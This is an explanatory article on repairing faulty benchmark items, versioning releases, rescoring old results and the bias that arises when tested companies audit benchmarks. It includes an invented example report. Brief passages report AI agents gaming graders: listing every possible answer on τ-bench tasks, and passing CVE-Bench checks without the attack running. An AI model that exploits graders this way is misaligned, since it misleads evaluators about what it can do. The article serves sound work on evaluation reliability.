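When auditors find a faulty item, the benchmark's builder can remove it, repair it or accept more than one answer. The choice affects scores, difficulty and comparisons with older results.

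| Treatment | Effect on scores | Effect on difficulty | Results for older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the item | Usually up, if models mostly failed it | Test gets easier if most faults are in hard items | Recount without the item |
| Correct the key | Up or down | Question stays the same | Rescore saved answers |
| Rewrite the question | Up or down | Question may get easier or harder | Run the models again |
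| Accept further answers | Up or unchanged | Guessing gets easier | Rescore saved answers |

Removing items is the easiest fix and suits those whose correct answer nobody can determine. But if a builder removes many hard items, a model's average score rises even if its ability at each difficulty level hasn't changed.

Repairing a faulty item keeps it in the benchmark, but someone has to decide what the question was meant to test. In one Terminal-Bench task, the tests required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, but the instructions didn't mention this. The maintainers added the requirement to the instructions. Dropping it from the tests instead would have made a different task. When a repair changes an item's difficulty, Buchanan and colleagues recommend documenting the change rather than adjusting the task to restore its old pass rate. That seems right, since the old pass rate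 resulted partly from the fault.

Repairs can also lower scores. Across 19 agents, repairs to Terminal-Bench changed scores by up to 12 points. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to above 50%, while some other tasks became stricter. The two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version.

If a question turns out to have several correct answers, the grader should accept all of them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* mentions multiple-choice items with duplicate options, where the obvious fix is to accept both copies. When the builder can't decide which of two options is correct, accepting both hides the problem and doubles the chance of guessing correctly. Open-ended questions also let a model offer many answers at once. An agent could pass some τ-bench tasks by listing every possible answer, so the grader should require the model to give a single answer.

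#### Contested and changing answers

Some questions have no answer that all competent people accept. For subjective labels, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends metrics that reflect the spread of people's judgments. One way is to give partial credit. If six of ten specialists choose A and four choose B, a grader can award 0.6 points for A and 0.4 for B. The highest possible score on that item is then 0.6, so the builder also has to publish the maximum score for the whole test.

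If an item cannot be defensibly repaired or given partial credit, it can go into a separate "uncertain" set, as in HLE-Verified. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of how well models read long documents, instead keeps and lists about 95 disputed items whose answer keys the researchers could not prove wrong.

Other answers are correct only for a time. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, changed its answer key on acute rheumatic fever in October 2026 to match the current guideline. Its developers rescored most of the affected results from saved answers, without rerunning any model. Such a key should carry a date, because the correct answer can change within months.

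### A model report

The following report is for an invented chemistry benchmark of 500 items. Specialists assigned the three tiers before any model took the test, and two specialists then answered every item without seeing the answer key. They found 40 faulty items and could not settle another 20. The builders repaired 28 of the faulty items and removed the other 12. The 20 unsettled items became a separate uncertain set, which leaves 468 items in version 1.1.

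| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items in version 1.0 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 500 |
| Faulty items | 3% | 8% | 18% | 8% |
| Faulty items, if every uncertain one is faulty | 4% | 11% | 30% | 12% |
| Estimated ceiling, version 1.0 | 96–97% | 89–92% | 70–82% | 88–92% |
| Model's score, version 1.0 | 92.0% | 73.0% | 40.0% | 74.0% |
| Model's score, version 1.1 | 94.9% | 79.5% | 50.0% | 80.8% |
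| Model's score on the 440 items left unchanged | 94.8% | 79.8% | 50.0% | 81.6% |
| Passes in the uncertain set (old keys) | 1 of 2 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 12 | 5 of 20 |

Notes under the table would give the details that a reader needs to check it:

- The 95% margin on the version 1.1 score is ±3.6 points for the whole test and ±11 points for the hard tier.
- The grader scored all 500 answers. The report names the versions of the model and the grader, and the model's settings.
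- In a trial on items that other specialists had already found faulty, the auditors caught 40 of 50. They have therefore probably missed about ten faults here, which puts the ceiling of version 1.1 near 98%.
- The report names who paid for the audit and links to a list of every change, with reasons.

The ceiling is the score of a model that answers every sound item correctly and gets no credit on faulty ones. The range depends on how many of the uncertain keys are right.

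A reader who saw only the original scores would think the model was 52 points worse on hard items than on easy ones, but on version 1.1 the gap is 45 points. In this example, the hard tier is both noisier and harder than the easy tier.

Removing items also changes the mix of difficulty. Hard items make up 20% of version 1.0 but only 16% of the 440 unchanged items. If the three tiers kept their original weights, the score on the unchanged items would be 79.8% instead of 81.6%, so 1.8 points of the rise come from a smaller share of hard items. On version 1.1, which keeps the repaired items, this effect is only one point.

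One public leaderboard shows why the note on graded answers is needed. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined a customer-service test on which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so the leaderboard had graded only 51% of its attempts and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded attempts by the benchmark's own rule, the general agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed.

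More test items would narrow the reported margins of error, but they wouldn't remove the effect of wrong answer keys. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of 445 language-model benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so many reports lack even a margin of error.

### Versions and old scores

Corrections make it harder to compare new results with old ones. A reader who maintains benchmarks raised this objection in reply to jonathanpgabor's post, which had called for small corrective releases such as a "Terminal-Bench 2.1". The reader said that rerunning old models is slow and expensive, and sometimes impossible because companies have withdrawn them. A benchmark that keeps changing is also much less useful as a fixed point of comparison.

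The Terminal-Bench 2.1 results show that converting old scores with a simple formula can replace new runs for tracking a trend across many models, but is too rough for comparing two close ones. Across the 19 agents, the new score was roughly 1.04 times the old one plus 2.1 points, so an agent with 50% on the old version should get about 54% on the new one. The order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, but Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code scored more than seven points above the formula's prediction and climbed three places.

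Even a correct fix to a grader can change a ranking. Liu regraded the saved results of 17 submissions to τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with an officially announced fix. The fix reversed four of the 136 pairwise orderings and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Rescoring can also go wrong unnoticed. On another part of the benchmark, the regrading program misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error.

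The safest practice is to freeze each release and put corrections in a new one. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) permits comparisons only within one official release, which fixes the tasks, code, websites and system images. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a test of software that detects malicious add-ons for AI agents, requires a new release for any revised label but lets new leaderboard entries join the existing one. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) recommends rerunning the baseline models after a benchmark's protocol is corrected and marking older results as obtained under the old protocol.

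If builders save every model's answer and result for each item, they can compare old and new models, even ones a company has withdrawn, on the items that no release has changed, such as the 440 in the invented report. This comparison is fair only if the unchanged items still cover all difficulty tiers.

### Corrections by the companies being tested

AI companies make many of the corrections to benchmarks because they have the money, models and incentive to do the audits. They can bias the results even if all their corrections are right.

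Suppose that two equally good models each pass 80% of 900 sound items and half of 100 faulty ones, and that which faulty items one model passes is independent of which the other passes. Both score 77%. The company behind the first model audits only that model's failures and removes the 50 faulty items it finds there. Its model now leads by 81.1% to 78.4%, even though the models are equally good and every removal was justified.

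A random sample of all items avoids this bias. An outside specialist should make the final decision on each item, and the company should publish both the items it changed and those it examined but left unchanged.

A company's proposed repairs to a benchmark need outside review even when they are sound, because the repairs can change how its own models rank. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, published its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and flagged the instructions of 11 tasks, all of which are among the 28 repaired in version 2.1. With extended time limits, GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on the repaired version and overtook GPT 5.4, which hardly gained. This is no evidence of favouritism, since the benchmark's maintainers reviewed the repairs and Claude Opus 4.6 also gained a great deal.

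Humanity's First Exam raises a similar concern. Google built the test, made most of its images with Gemini, uses Gemini as the grader and keeps 432 of the 544 questions private. OpenAI's models took the top two places, so there's no obvious sign of favouritism. Keeping questions private helps stop models from training on them, but it prevents outsiders from checking the answer keys. A builder could let a few independent auditors see a random sample of the private questions under a confidentiality agreement.

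### Published checklists

Since 2025, several groups have published guidance on building benchmarks and reporting scores. Bean and colleagues focus on *construct validity*, or whether a benchmark measures the ability it claims to measure. In their checklist, they advise builders to verify all items, check whether failures come from something other than a lack of the intended ability, and compare results on a revised benchmark with those on the original.

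The checklist by Zhu and colleagues for AI agent benchmarks covers whether a task is solvable only with the intended ability, whether the grader correctly detects success, and how builders report flaws they can't avoid. For those flaws, the team recommends estimating the noise in the answer keys from a sample. Of ten well-known benchmarks, seven had problems with their tasks, seven with their grading and all ten with their reporting. The team also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability. For one kind of attack, the grader had checked only for a "sleep" command in the database log, so agents could pass without the command ever running. This had inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

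Government guidance has mostly addressed people who run existing benchmarks. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft guide to voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) for independent testers. It recommends inspecting items by hand where possible, checking automated grading against human judgments on a representative sample, and reporting uncertainty.

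The network also recommends three-part version numbers, in which the last part changes for a bug fix. People tend to ignore the last part when they compare scores, but correcting a grader is a bug fix and can reorder a leaderboard. Builders who use this scheme should state with each release whether its scores are comparable with earlier ones, as the developers of *AusClinBench* do.

Neither the network's guidance nor the checklist by Bean's team includes reporting the rate of label errors at each level of difficulty. A builder can follow both and still publish a set of hard questions on which models score low largely because of errors in the answer key.
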